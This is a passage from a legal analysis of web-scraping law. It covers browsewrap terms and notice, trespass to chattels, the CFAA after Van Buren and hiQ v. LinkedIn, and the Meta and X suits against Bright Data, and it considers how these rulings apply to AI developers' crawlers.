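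In *Cairo, Inc. v. Crossmedia Services, Inc.* (2005), in the Northern District of California, Cairo admitted knowing about the website's terms, and the judge was also prepared to infer knowledge from its visits. CrossMedia put retailers' weekly advertising circulars online, on more than 250 websites. Nearly all its pages carried a notice that anyone who continued past the page or used the site agreed to the linked terms, which banned robots and required any lawsuit to take place in Chicago. Cairo, whose website let shoppers search for local sales, copied the circulars with crawlers that, by CrossMedia's count, made many thousands of visits a month. CrossMedia sent a warning letter on November 1, 2004. Eleven days later Cairo sued in California, asking for a ruling that it had done nothing wrong.

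Cairo presented evidence that its crawlers could not read terms of use and did not report finding any. But it admitted knowing of CrossMedia's terms since the day before the letter, and it kept using the site. Under *Register.com*, that was enough to bind it to the terms, including the Chicago clause, which Cairo denied knowing about. Judge James Ware added that Cairo's "repeated and automated use" of the pages could justify treating it as having known the terms even earlier.

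This second ground comes closest to binding a company to terms that only its crawler has encountered. Ware cited *Register.com* to support it, but Verio had received the full terms with every answer and had admitted knowing them. He also limited his findings to where the case should proceed, and the court marked the order not for citation.

*Cairo v. Crossmedia Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the judge's unquestioning reliance on *Register.com* "troubling." It objected that the Second Circuit had confused contract with quasi-contract, a doctrine under which a court can make people pay for a benefit whether or not they promised to. The objection is a good one, because quasi-contract could let the owner of the fruit stand recover the value of the apples without proving any agreement, but it would not show that the visitor had agreed to litigate in Chicago.

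**Southwest v. BoardFirst.** In 2007, a federal trial court in Texas found that BoardFirst knew of the terms on Southwest Airlines' website because of a warning letter. Southwest did not assign seats, and the first 45 passengers to check in for a flight boarded first. BoardFirst checked passengers in through Southwest's website and charged $5 if it got them into that group. The site's terms, behind a link in small black print at the bottom of the home page, prohibited commercial use.

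A footer link like this would probably not have bound a consumer, but Southwest had also written to BoardFirst. Samson's *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Boardfirst LLC* recounts that the court found BoardFirst had known the terms at least since its founder received a letter dated December 20, 2005. By continuing to use the site, the company "bound itself to the contractual obligations imposed by the Terms." BoardFirst argued that its customers had authorized it to check them in, but the court rejected that defence and permanently barred the company from using the site commercially.

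Southwest has since relied on the BoardFirst ruling in claims against scrapers, although BoardFirst was not one. In 2019 a Texas judge let Southwest's contract claim proceed against Roundpipe, which scraped fares to tell customers when the price of a ticket they had bought fell. Proskauer notes that Southwest had sent Roundpipe a warning letter too.

In *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Kiwi.com, Inc.* (N.D. Tex. 2021), the airline won a preliminary injunction against an online travel agency that scraped its fares and resold its tickets. Kiwi argued that conduct that breaches a contract from the start cannot show agreement to it. The judge found no persuasive authority for this rule, which would let anyone escape a contract by breaching it immediately. Southwest also had stronger evidence than it had in *BoardFirst*. Kiwi had received several warnings and bought more than 20,000 flights, each time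 clicking a "Purchase" button below a sentence stating that the click meant agreement.

A scraper is not bound by a site's terms just because it is a business, or even a competitor. In *Cvent, Inc. v. Eventbrite, Inc.* (Eastern District of Virginia, 2010), Cvent, which ran an online database of meeting venues, alleged that Eventbrite had paid an engineer in 2008 to copy the database for its own venue directory. Cvent's terms stated that "No competitors or future competitors are permitted access to our site." The link to them was one of 28 at the foot of the home page, in small white type, and led to a page that linked to three different sets of terms. Judge Leonie Brinkema concluded that no reasonable user could be expected to notice the terms.

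The judge dismissed the contract claim because Cvent had not alleged enough facts to make a contract plausible. According to Williams Mullen's *EDVA concludes webscraping claims are preempted copyright act and dismisses them*, she asked whether Eventbrite had actual or constructive knowledge of the terms and had shown assent to them. (Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to someone who ought to have noticed.) *Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Largely Gutted*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the claim would otherwise have survived, because the judge had rejected Eventbrite's argument that copyright law displaced it.

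Her account of the complaint describes a single commission, which Eventbrite had paid for by November 2008, and mentions no warning letter. Cvent sued in 2010. A letter sent while the copying was still going on might have put Eventbrite in BoardFirst's position.

Later cases have also depended on what the website's owner could allege about the scraper's knowledge of the terms. In 2017 a court let Oilpro, a networking site for the oil and gas industry, sue a competitor that it accused of copying its pages. Oilpro had alleged that the competitor "knew or should have known" of its terms (*Website copying allegations allow potpourri of claims*, 2017). In a case covered in Proskauer's *CFAA and Breach of Contract Claims Dismissed in Website Data Scraping Suit* (2018), the court dismissed the contract claim because the scraper had no notice of the browsewrap terms. The judge allowed the plaintiff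 to file a new complaint, and Proskauer wondered whether earlier discussions between the two companies might have given the scraper notice.

A warning letter is inexpensive and avoids most of the argument about type size and link placement. But the site owner has to know who runs the crawler, and under the reasoning in *BoardFirst*, the letter affects only what that company does afterwards. This seriously limits its usefulness against an AI developer, which may have copied everything it wants from the site before the letter arrives.

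### When a crawler's load counts as trespass

Register.com also won on trespass to chattels, and Parker agreed with his colleagues on this claim. The trial judge found that Verio's software used a significant part of the capacity of Register.com's computers, though not enough to disable them by itself. But the judge thought it highly probable that other companies would copy Verio if the court allowed the practice, and that their combined queries would crash the system. Verio objected that Register.com had never told it not to use robots, but the Second Circuit answered that the lawsuit had given Verio that notice.

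*Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My*, a 2001 study of contracts that restrict bots, reports that Verio accounted for at most 2.3% of the queries to Register.com's system. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, an earlier California case about a site that gathered auction listings, the figure was 1.53%. Critics complained that both courts had counted the load from robots that did not yet exist, and so had accepted possible future harm as an actual injury.

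The *Ticketmaster* court was stricter about trespass. In 2000 it required physical harm to the computers or "some obstruction of [their] basic function," as the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions reports, and found neither. InternetNews' *Tickets.com Wins One* quotes the court's observation that Tickets.com's use of the site "appears very small." The court rejected the trespass claim again in 2003.

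In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that, under California law, an electronic message is not a trespass to chattels unless it damages the system or impairs its functioning. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six rounds of emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel told him to stop, tried to block the messages, and complained of the working time they cost. The emails did not damage its computers or slow them down, and Intel's real complaint was about what they said. The majority said that in the earlier robot cases, the defendant had interfered with a system or threatened to.

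Under *Hamidi*, someone who crawls a site despite a clear ban commits trespass only if the crawling damages or impairs the site's servers. The *Register.com* court applied New York law, so *Hamidi* did not overrule its decision, but a plaintiff in California would need better evidence of server strain than a prediction that others would imitate the crawler.

### Should the rule extend to AI crawlers?

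The 2001 study recommended contract claims because they do not depend on server load. It also gave an economic defense of contracts that bar bots, focusing on price-comparison sites, which many people expected to make markets more competitive. If shoppers moved to these sites too quickly, the study argued, sellers might collude on prices or fight repeated price wars with swarms of bots. Letting shops keep bots out would slow the change. This argument has little to do with copying text to train a model. The study also called for a technical standard that would let bots through when they served fair use, because enforceable bans could block work in the public interest.

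In *Terms of Use*, law professor Lemley (2006) found that almost every court that had refused to enforce browsewrap had done so to protect consumers, while almost every court that had enforced it had done so against a business. Lemley expected browsewrap to go on binding businesses but not consumers.

Knowledge of the terms may explain the pattern better than commercial status does. Verio and Cairo admitted that they knew the terms, and BoardFirst had received a letter about them. Eventbrite was just as commercial but won because the plaintiff could not show that it knew the terms.

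Lemley did not welcome the trend, because he thought enforcing browsewrap between businesses would produce a "battle of the terms," like the older problem in sales law when a buyer and seller exchange standard forms that contradict each other. AI companies publish website terms too. If a crawler's visit binds an AI company to a newspaper's terms, a visit by the newspaper's staff may bind the newspaper to the AI company's terms, and the two sets could conflict over how each side can use the other's content.

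Atkinson cites *Register.com* and *Cairo* as cases in which proof of notice made browsewrap enforceable. Atkinson goes further by proposing to bind the operator of any crawler that copies a site's terms page, on the grounds that a crawler is a tool, like a hammer. Atkinson calls the opposite view "GenAI exceptionalism" because it would let a company avoid terms by breaking them on a larger scale than any person could. The proposal would exempt non-profit groups that mainly do scientific research.

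Comparing a crawler to a tool explains why its operator is responsible for what it does, but not why the operator would know the terms it copied. A builder is liable for what the hammer hits, but the owner of a photocopier does not learn a contract's terms just because the machine copied it. The law attributes an agent's knowledge, such as an employee's, to another party, but Atkinson insists that crawlers are not agents. Atkinson does require people to understand that terms apply, so someone at the company operating the crawler must still have understood this. Verio had such people, and Cairo had them from the day before the letter. Only Ware's remark about imputed knowledge goes as far as Atkinson needs, and it came in a ruling about venue.

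Atkinson also sees a tension with the AI companies' position on copyright. Some scholars defend training as fair use partly because they believe the software does not take in a text's expression. If that is right, even a flashing banner across every page would give a crawler no notice of the terms. Atkinson argues that if a crawler can receive notice, it is odd to claim that it does not take in expression. But a court could consistently find that a company knew a site's terms and that its model used the site's articles in a way copyright allows, because the first finding concerns what the company's staff knew and the second concerns how the articles were used.

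Reddit has since pleaded several theories of notice against Anthropic. Cairo could truthfully tell the court that its crawlers were unable to read terms of use, but an AI developer could now have a language model read every terms page it downloads and list the sites that forbid scraping. A developer that did this would have actual knowledge of the terms, and one that chose not to would find it harder than Cairo did to explain why it did not know them.

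## Public pages and the computer-access statute: hiQ v. LinkedIn

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies whether or not a scraper has agreed to any terms. LinkedIn invoked it in 2017, when it told the data company hiQ Labs to stop copying its members' public profiles. hiQ sued and won twice on the CFAA in the court of appeals, then lost much of the case over LinkedIn's terms. hiQ ended the dispute in 2022 by accepting a $500,000 judgment against it.

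### When access is unauthorized

The CFAA covers practically every computer connected to the internet. It prohibits people who have no permission to enter a computer from accessing it "without authorization," and it prohibits people who do have permission from exceeding it by obtaining or altering information they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

Neither phrase specifies how a computer's owner sets the limits on access. If violating a written policy is enough to make access unlawful, an employee who checks football scores on an office computer may be committing a federal crime, and so may a scraper that ignores a clause behind a footer link. Appeals courts disagreed about this for years, as the Ninth Circuit recounted in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). The First Circuit held in 2001 that breaching a confidentiality agreement could make access unauthorized, and the Eleventh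 Circuit held in 2010 that breaking an employer's policy on the use of its databases could exceed authorized access. The Ninth Circuit read the statute more narrowly in 2012, as a law against breaking into computers, not against misusing the information on them.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court sided with the narrower reading. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had valid access to the database, but his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. Justice Barrett's majority opinion described liability under both phrases as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry." A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it, such as a file, folder or database. Van Buren could enter the database,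 so his improper purpose did not make him liable. The majority warned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of otherwise law-abiding people who break computer-use policies.

The Court did not decide whether only technical limits count as gates, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged the justices to count only those limits. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, a footnote in the opinion hints that the test might rest on authentication, such as entering a correct password.

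The unanswered question determines whether a ban on scraping in a site's terms can have any effect under the CFAA. If only a technical barrier can close a gate, the ban has none. If a written rule can also close one, a site could argue that a term forbidding bots to enter does so. A term that only restricts what visitors may do with the pages would still not count, because *Van Buren* held that violating a limit based on purpose does not violate the statute.

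### Facebook's letter to Power Ventures

The Ninth Circuit had already dealt with written bans in *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's content from several social networks. Users gave it their Facebook usernames and passwords, and its scripts logged in to their accounts to download and upload material for them. Power also sent promotional messages through the accounts. *Catching Up on Ninth Circuit CFAA Jurisprudence*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Facebook had an approved channel for such services, Facebook Connect, which Power did not use. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power got around the block and carried on.

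The judges held that Power had implied permission at first but lost it when it received the letter. After that, its visits were "without authorization," even though the account holders had consented to them, because Facebook owned the computers and had withdrawn its permission. The same decision, which some databases list as *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016) after another defendant, also established that a company cannot escape liability by "technological gamesmanship" or by getting a third party to help it gain access. The appeals court nevertheless set aside the damages and injunction Facebook had won and told the trial court to reconsider them.

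In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that violating a website's terms of use, "without more," cannot create liability under the CFAA. Browsewrap alone is therefore not enough in that circuit, even when a visitor clearly knows of the terms. Facebook met the requirement for something more because it had sent Power an individual letter and used a login that kept out everyone it had not admitted.

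The ruling has become newly important because AI agents now log in to websites at their users' request, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. In 2017 it gave LinkedIn the argument that if a letter could end a company's permission to enter Facebook accounts, it might also end a company's permission to open pages that everyone else could read.

### LinkedIn's letter to hiQ

hiQ, founded in 2012, sold employers two kinds of report on their own staff. Keeper predicted which employees other companies were most likely to recruit, and Skill Mapper summarized the skills of a workforce. Both relied on LinkedIn profiles that members had made visible to anyone, with or without an account. hiQ's bots copied names, job titles, work histories and skills from these profiles. LinkedIn's robots.txt file barred automated access except by approved crawlers such as Google's, and the company blocked about 95 million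 scraping attempts a day.

LinkedIn's staff had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, and one employee won an award there in 2016. LinkedIn was meanwhile developing a product similar to Skill Mapper. The Northern District of California's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022) describes evidence that includes emails LinkedIn employees exchanged after hiQ's April 2017 conference. In one, an employee asked about the policy on blocking "(soon-to-be) competitors" from scraping and welcomed the prospect of "knocking out the competition."

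On May 23, 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter. LinkedIn accused hiQ of breaching its User Agreement and warned that any further access to LinkedIn's data would violate the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and California's computer-crime statute and trespass law. LinkedIn also restricted hiQ's company page and said it had installed technical measures to keep hiQ out.

hiQ sued in June. Its customers included eBay, Capital One and GoDaddy, and it argued that LinkedIn was wrongfully interfering with those contracts. In August, in the Northern District of California's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2017), Judge Edward Chen granted a preliminary injunction. He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw its letter, remove the barriers that kept hiQ from public profiles, and put up no new ones. In most scraping cases the website sues the scraper. Here the scraper was the plaintiff,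 and LinkedIn raised the CFAA as a defence.

### What the appeals court decided about public profiles

LinkedIn argued on appeal that any scraping after the letter was unauthorized access, so hiQ was breaking federal law and could not use state law to protect its business. The Ninth Circuit left the injunction in place in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2019). In 2021 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Van Buren*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction again in April 2022, in an opinion by Judge Marsha Berzon.

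Her first argument was about ordinary language. "Authorization" suggests that an owner admits certain people and keeps out the rest. If a shopping mall open to anyone turns away a troublemaker, people would normally call that a ban, but the other customers still do not need authorization to walk in.

Berzon found support in the statute's history. The original 1984 version protected only government computers and those holding national security or financial data, none of which were open to the public. Legislators compared the offence to "breaking and entering." When Congress extended the ban to other computers in 1996, legislators said they wanted to protect privacy and confidentiality. The CFAA is also primarily a criminal statute, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused, even in civil cases.

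From this she derived three kinds of computer system:

| System | Example | Effect of withdrawing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the public, no permission needed | A public LinkedIn profile | Probably none under the CFAA |
| Permission needed and given | An account opened with its holder's password | Further access is unauthorized |
| Permission needed and not given | An account opened with a stolen password | There was none to withdraw |

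In Berzon's view, *Van Buren* fit this scheme because a public website has "erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place." *Power Ventures* did not help LinkedIn either, because Facebook had required a username and password, whereas anyone with a web browser could see what hiQ copied.

A cease-and-desist letter therefore has different effects under contract law and the CFAA. A publisher that sends one to an AI developer about scraping publicly available articles probably gains nothing under the CFAA, but it can use the letter to prove that the developer knew the site's terms, as Southwest did against BoardFirst. If the developer has been logging in to a subscribers' archive, the letter may also make any later visit a violation of the CFAA.

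The judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction, so a trial could still have produced a different answer, though the opinion is often cited as if it had settled these points. They used a sliding scale, under which a company facing much greater hardship than its opponent needs to raise only "serious questions" about the merits. They applied this lower standard because hiQ's chief executive had testified that the business could not survive without the profiles. They held that hiQ had raised serious questions about LinkedIn's CFAA defence, and added that copying data open to the public was "likely" not to be access without authorization.

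The ruling also leaves room for argument about technical blocks. The judges classed LinkedIn's public profiles as open even though they knew it detected and slowed scrapers. They wrote that a person violates the statute by getting around "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions," and gave usernames and passwords as examples. They did not separately consider whether evading a system that blocks every bot could also violate the statute. Facts that emerged later made that question harder. Since 2014 hiQ had been buying access to other IP addresses, varying the timing of its requests and imitating human visitors to escape LinkedIn's general defences. By the spring of 2017 those defences were stopping at least 99% of its attempts.

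A site's lawyers could compare such a system to a gate that lets people through and keeps software out. A scraper's lawyers would reply that the system does not check whether a visitor has permission, and that the information behind it is public. The scraper's argument is closer to Berzon's reasoning, which depends on whether the information is open to the general public, but the opinion does not rule out the site's argument.

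Another obstacle to a CFAA claim is the type of loss it requires. The Supreme Court wrote in *Van Buren* that the statute's provisions on civil lawsuits concern technological harms, such as corrupted files. Berzon noted that LinkedIn had not alleged that hiQ's scraping of public profiles caused such harm.

The judges also worried that letting a platform choose who may copy public data could create "information monopolies," since LinkedIn did not own its members' profiles and was itself using them to build products. LinkedIn replied that sites would have to choose between exposing themselves to attack and hiding their pages behind passwords, but the judges thought the injunction left it free to defend itself against malicious visitors. In response to the complaint that scrapers were free riders, they observed that LinkedIn could stop making profiles public, though this would hurt its members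 and might reduce its own revenue. A publisher that puts its pages behind a login gains a CFAA claim and can also have readers tick a box accepting its terms when they open an account.

### The User Agreement

LinkedIn's contract claim was not before the appeals court. Berzon listed breach of contract among the claims that might still be available to victims of scraping, along with trespass to chattels, copyright infringement and several others. When the case went back to Judge Chen, LinkedIn asked him to rule on the contract claim without a trial.

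hiQ was poorly placed to deny that it had a contract. It had accepted the User Agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions from LinkedIn, and it had a company page on the site. Its chief executive had received an email quoting the ban on scraping in 2015. hiQ did not dispute that the agreement had bound it. It argued instead that the terms were ambiguous and that LinkedIn had lost the right to enforce them.

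The agreement warned members that others could "see, copy and use" information they shared. hiQ claimed that this contradicted the ban on scraping. Chen disagreed in his November 2022 ruling, because warning members that strangers may copy their profiles does not give strangers permission to do it with bots. hiQ also produced evidence that LinkedIn scraped its competitors and that its own parent company scraped LinkedIn. Chen held that such evidence could not contradict a clear written term, and that the agreement unambiguously prohibited what hiQ had done.

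Under the CFAA, the same conduct had looked lawful because the profiles were open to everyone. That didn't affect the contract claim, since a company can promise not to do something the law would otherwise allow. hiQ had promised not to use bots on LinkedIn's services, and it had used bots there.

hiQ had also broken a second promise. It hired contractors, whom it called "turkers," to log in to LinkedIn and check by hand that it had matched profiles to the right employees. When LinkedIn restricted their real accounts, hiQ told them to open fake ones, and its training document called this "a good idea." The User Agreement forbade false identities. hiQ argued that it was not responsible for independent contractors, but Chen found that it had controlled how they logged in and that they had acted as its agents. LinkedIn did not have to prove any actual harm, because California law allows nominal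 damages for breach of contract. This part of the case would have been risky for hiQ even under the CFAA, since the contractors had gone behind the login.

Chen left several issues for trial:

| Issue | Ruling in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Whether scraping breached the agreement | Decided: it did |
| Whether the fake accounts breached it | Decided: they did, and hiQ had no defence |
| Whether LinkedIn had given up its right to object to the scraping (waiver) | Left to trial |
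| Whether its conduct had led hiQ to rely on its tolerance (estoppel) | Left to trial |
| Whether LinkedIn had brought its CFAA claim too late | Left to trial |
| hiQ's claims of interference and unfair competition | Decided: LinkedIn won |

The result on the contract claim was therefore mixed. LinkedIn won outright only on the fake accounts. Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022) explains that hiQ had breached the agreement by scraping, but its defences of waiver and estoppel prevented judgment for either side on that part of the claim. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can* (2022), summarized the ruling less precisely as a win for LinkedIn on its contract claim.

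hiQ raised waiver and estoppel as defences. A party waives a contractual right by acting in a way that leads others reasonably to believe it has given the right up. LinkedIn had taken no legal action against hiQ for years, and its employees had gone to hiQ's conferences. Chen thought a jury could conclude that LinkedIn had known about the scraping since 2014 and tolerated it, and that hiQ had relied on that tolerance in building its business. Neither defence applied to the fake accounts, because there was no evidence that LinkedIn had known about them before the lawsuit.

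A publisher that has seen an AI company's crawler in its server logs for years without objecting could face the same defences, but the crawler's operator would need more than the publisher's silence. hiQ had evidence that LinkedIn staff spoke at hiQ's events and accepted its awards, and even then Judge Chen left the question to a jury.

A plaintiff must bring a CFAA claim within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. hiQ argued that LinkedIn should have discovered the scraping by late 2014. In October of that year, a LinkedIn employee had written to colleagues that hiQ might be "scraping our site" and suggested that someone go to its conference to find out. No one went or told the legal department.

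Chen could not decide without a trial whether those employees' suspicions counted as LinkedIn's knowledge. Under California law, they did if the employees had a duty to report them. The employees worked on LinkedIn's own hiring and had no formal role in preventing scraping. But LinkedIn had assigned very few people to prevent scraping, so a jury might find that it expected everyone to report it. The same rule could help a website prove that a scraping company knew its terms. An engineer who notices a ban on crawling while setting up a crawler probably has a duty to mention it, but a recruiter at the same company who reads the terms probably does not.

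hiQ also lost the claims on which it had won its injunction. California protects communications that people make in anticipation of a lawsuit, whatever their motives, provided they are seriously considering one. Chen found that LinkedIn had been, and hiQ's own damages expert had attributed the company's collapse to the cease-and-desist letter. LinkedIn's emails about knocking out the competition, which might have impressed a jury, were therefore irrelevant to those claims. The judge had already lifted the injunction in August 2022, because hiQ was no longer in business. Its employees had left, it had wound down operations in 2018, and it had let the cloud accounts holding its scraping records lapse. Chen penalized it for the lost evidence.

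### The judgment and what people made of it

On December 6, 2022, the two companies filed their *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022). Chen approved it two days later, according to *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (Neuburger, 2022). The judgment against hiQ was for $500,000. hiQ had to delete its scraping software and the profiles it had collected, and it could not use automated means to copy LinkedIn data again, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not." The companies also signed a separate, confidential settlement.

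hiQ made concessions that LinkedIn had not won in court. It accepted that LinkedIn had suffered the $5,000 loss required for a civil CFAA claim, and that it could establish liability based on hiQ's "data collection practices" as well as its use of fake accounts. It also accepted liability for trespass to chattels and misappropriation. A scraper reading only this document might conclude that copying public profiles violates the CFAA after all. But hiQ was a defunct company settling a case, and no judge ruled on these points. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that the concessions are an agreement between the parties and do not serve as precedent.

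*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is often wrongly cited as having made scraping legal. The Ninth Circuit considered one statute and one kind of page, at a preliminary stage, and explicitly left other claims open. Its reading of the CFAA is persuasive, and website owners in the western states are unlikely to succeed in using the statute against someone who copies public pages. Courts elsewhere may read the statute differently to the extent *Van Buren* allows. Even in the Ninth Circuit, a scraper that has accepted a ban on automated access can owe damages for breaking it.

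Farella Braun + Martel, the law firm that had represented hiQ, is more optimistic in *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*. It argues that the final injunction did not affect the CFAA principles and that the trend towards open access to public data "remains intact." The firm is right about the CFAA, but its argument is less reassuring for a company like hiQ, which won on the statute and still had to destroy its data.

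hiQ might have done better if it had never been LinkedIn's customer. The User Agreement claimed to bind visitors as well as members, simply because they used the site, but Chen did not need to decide whether that worked. Berzon had noted in a footnote that hiQ was no longer bound after LinkedIn ended its status as a user, and elsewhere that LinkedIn had not explained how it could still enforce the agreement. If that is right, LinkedIn could sue over what hiQ did as a member but not over what it did afterwards as a member of the public. Meta and X later tested this distinction against Bright Data, a company that scraped their sites while logged out.

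## Terms against a logged-out scraper: Meta and X against Bright Data

Bright Data, an Israeli company, copies public web pages on a large scale and sells the results. It also sells scraping tools and access to proxy servers, which make a customer's requests appear to come from other people's devices. It offered a set of 615 million Instagram records for $860,000. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Bright Data in January 2023, and X Corp., which owns the social network X (formerly Twitter), sued it that July.

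Meta and X both sued Bright Data for breaching terms that prohibited scraping, and both contract claims failed in the Northern District of California in 2024. Meta could not prove that Bright Data had logged in to scrape, and X did not at first allege that it had. Judge Edward Chen, who had decided *hiQ*, read Meta's terms as covering only what people do while logged in. Judge William Alsup held that X's terms bound Bright Data, but that copyright law prevented X from using them to stop the copying.

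### What counts as using Facebook

Bright Data used Facebook and Instagram accounts for advertising and accepted that Meta's terms bound it while those accounts were open. According to the Northern District of California's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Meta held a video call with Bright Data's executives on November 29, 2022, then emailed them the relevant terms and gave them 48 hours to stop scraping and selling its users' data. Bright Data continued scraping after its chief executive replied five days later that the company had closed its accounts and "affirmatively rejects" the terms.

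Southwest had beaten BoardFirst on similar facts. McCarthy notes in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* that scrapers that knew of a ban and ignored it had historically lost, whether or not they had logged in. Judge Chen reached a different result because he first asked what the ban covered.

Chen first looked for evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta showed that one of Bright Data's tools was compatible with Puppeteer, a program that can automate a login, and that Bright Data had at least once supplied Instagram data that was not public at the time. Chen replied that compatibility did not prove use, and that the data might have been public when Bright Data collected it. Meta also showed that Bright Data got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. Chen rejected the comparison to getting past a password, because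 any person could view the pages behind the puzzles.

The remaining issue was the wording of Facebook's terms, which prohibited people from using automated means to "access or collect data from our Products" without permission and from selling data obtained from its services. Read alone, those clauses would cover any bot. But the terms opened with a statement that they governed "your use" of Facebook, and Chen concluded that "use" meant what an account holder does while logged in.

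The best evidence for this reading was that Meta had deleted a sentence that, in 2009, bound anyone "accessing or using our website" to Facebook's terms, whether or not they were registered. Meta therefore knew how to write a clause that covered visitors, and its current terms had none. The section headed "Who can use Facebook" dealt with accounts and passwords, and Facebook's help pages stated that people had to create an account "in order to use Facebook." The terms also described personalized advertising as what users accepted in place of a fee, and Facebook needed users to be logged in to personalize ads. Visitors without accounts could not see the terms until they began to sign up.

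Meta had reasonable arguments too. The clause on automated collection did not mention accounts, and anyone who opens a Facebook page uses Meta's servers. Instagram's terms applied to people who "create an Instagram account or use Instagram," which suggests that a person can use Instagram without creating an account. Chen acknowledged that both readings were reasonable. He chose Bright Data's partly because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, especially when the other side could not negotiate the terms.

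Bright Data had Facebook accounts for part of the time it was scraping. Chen treated that as incidental, because nothing showed that the company had used the accounts, or anything it learned through them, to scrape. It had visited Facebook's public pages as anyone without an account could.

These arguments depend heavily on how Facebook drafted its terms. LinkedIn's User Agreement and X's terms both claimed to bind visitors as well as members, so a scraper could not rely on Chen's reading of "use" against either company. McCarthy asked whether Meta could amend its terms, send another warning letter and sue again under *Register.com*, and Chen's interpretation leaves that possible. Chen did not decide whether a scraper that knows of terms covering visitors accepts them by continuing to scrape, though he remarked that people who never see the terms cannot be bound by them.

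### The clause said to survive account closure

Meta also argued that the scraping ban continued indefinitely after Bright Data closed its accounts. Facebook's terms provided that closing an account ended the agreement but that certain provisions "will remain in place," including all of section 3, which contained the ban. Meta argued that if the ban ended when an account closed, people could scrape through an account and escape liability by closing it.

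Chen thought a narrower reading dealt with that worry. Meta could still sue over breaches committed before the account closed, and over the later sale of data collected in breach. But the clause did not cover scraping without an account that began after the closure and was unconnected to any earlier breach.

He reasoned that courts are reluctant to read unclear wording as a promise that lasts forever. He also pointed out that the clause appeared among provisions on matters such as liability and choice of law, which normally outlast a contract, and that parts of section 3, such as the rules on who may hold an account, could not apply to someone who no longer had one. Meta's reading would also have had the odd result that a person who opened a Facebook account and deleted it a minute later gave up, for life, a freedom that everyone else kept. Instagram's terms had no survival clause.

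An AI developer probably has advertising or recruitment accounts on most large platforms, as Bright Data did. If having an account bound the developer to the platform's terms on every later visit, courts would rarely need to decide whether browsewrap terms apply. Under Chen's ruling, an account does not automatically have that effect, but a platform could write terms that explicitly cover an account holder's logged-out crawlers. It would be harder to make such a ban outlast the account, since Chen noted that a perpetual ban would raise serious questions under the rules against unreasonable restraints of trade.

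His ruling of January 23, 2024, left Meta with one claim, that Bright Data had induced other people to break their contracts with Meta. He also allowed Meta to add a claim in quasi-contract. *Meta Drops Data Scraping Fight Against Israeli Co* (Atkins, 2024) reported that a month later Meta agreed to drop the remaining claim and gave up its right to appeal. Eric Goldman had predicted that Meta would "definitely" appeal. McCarthy (2024), in *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data*, found the decision not to appeal even more surprising than the ruling, because Meta had employed a team of lawyers for years to pursue scrapers. Meta may have decided that rewriting its terms was safer than risking a Ninth Circuit decision that made Chen's reasoning binding on federal trial courts across the circuit.

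### Bright Data's agreement with X

X's terms prohibited "scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without written consent, and X claimed that the terms bound everyone who viewed the site. Bright Data had accepted them by opening an account in 2016, but it told the court that it had since closed the account and had not agreed to anything by scraping while logged out.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (N.D. Cal. May 9, 2024), Judge Alsup decided that closing its account made no difference to whether Bright Data had agreed to X's terms. He wrote that the two-part test in *Berman* should protect many visitors from those terms, but not Bright Data, "a party with actual knowledge of the Terms at all relevant times." By continuing to scrape, Bright Data had impliedly agreed to them. Alsup thus applied the reasoning of *Register.com* to a logged-out scraper of public pages.

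He then divided X's complaint into two grievances, that Bright Data had entered X's systems without permission and that it had copied and sold the data it found there.

The first grievance failed for lack of harm. X asserted that the scraping had reduced the server capacity available to "legitimate users," but it gave no details, and its lawyer conceded at the hearing that X did not know how much intrusion there had been. Alsup would not assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person does. It may burden it less, because a browser loads dozens of files to display a page and a scraper may need only one. The contract claim over access failed for the same reason, since X had not alleged any damage caused by the automated visits themselves. (In *hiQ*, Chen had allowed LinkedIn's contract claim to succeed without proof of actual harm.)

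The second grievance raised the question of copyright preemption.

### The two steps of section 301

Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly displaces some state-law claims. Congress added it in 1976, when it replaced a divided system, in which state law protected unpublished works and federal law protected published ones, with a single federal system. Courts apply it in two steps:

1. The claim must concern the kind of material that copyright covers, such as writing, photographs or music. Courts interpret this broadly. A list of facts can satisfy it even though nobody can own a copyright in the facts.
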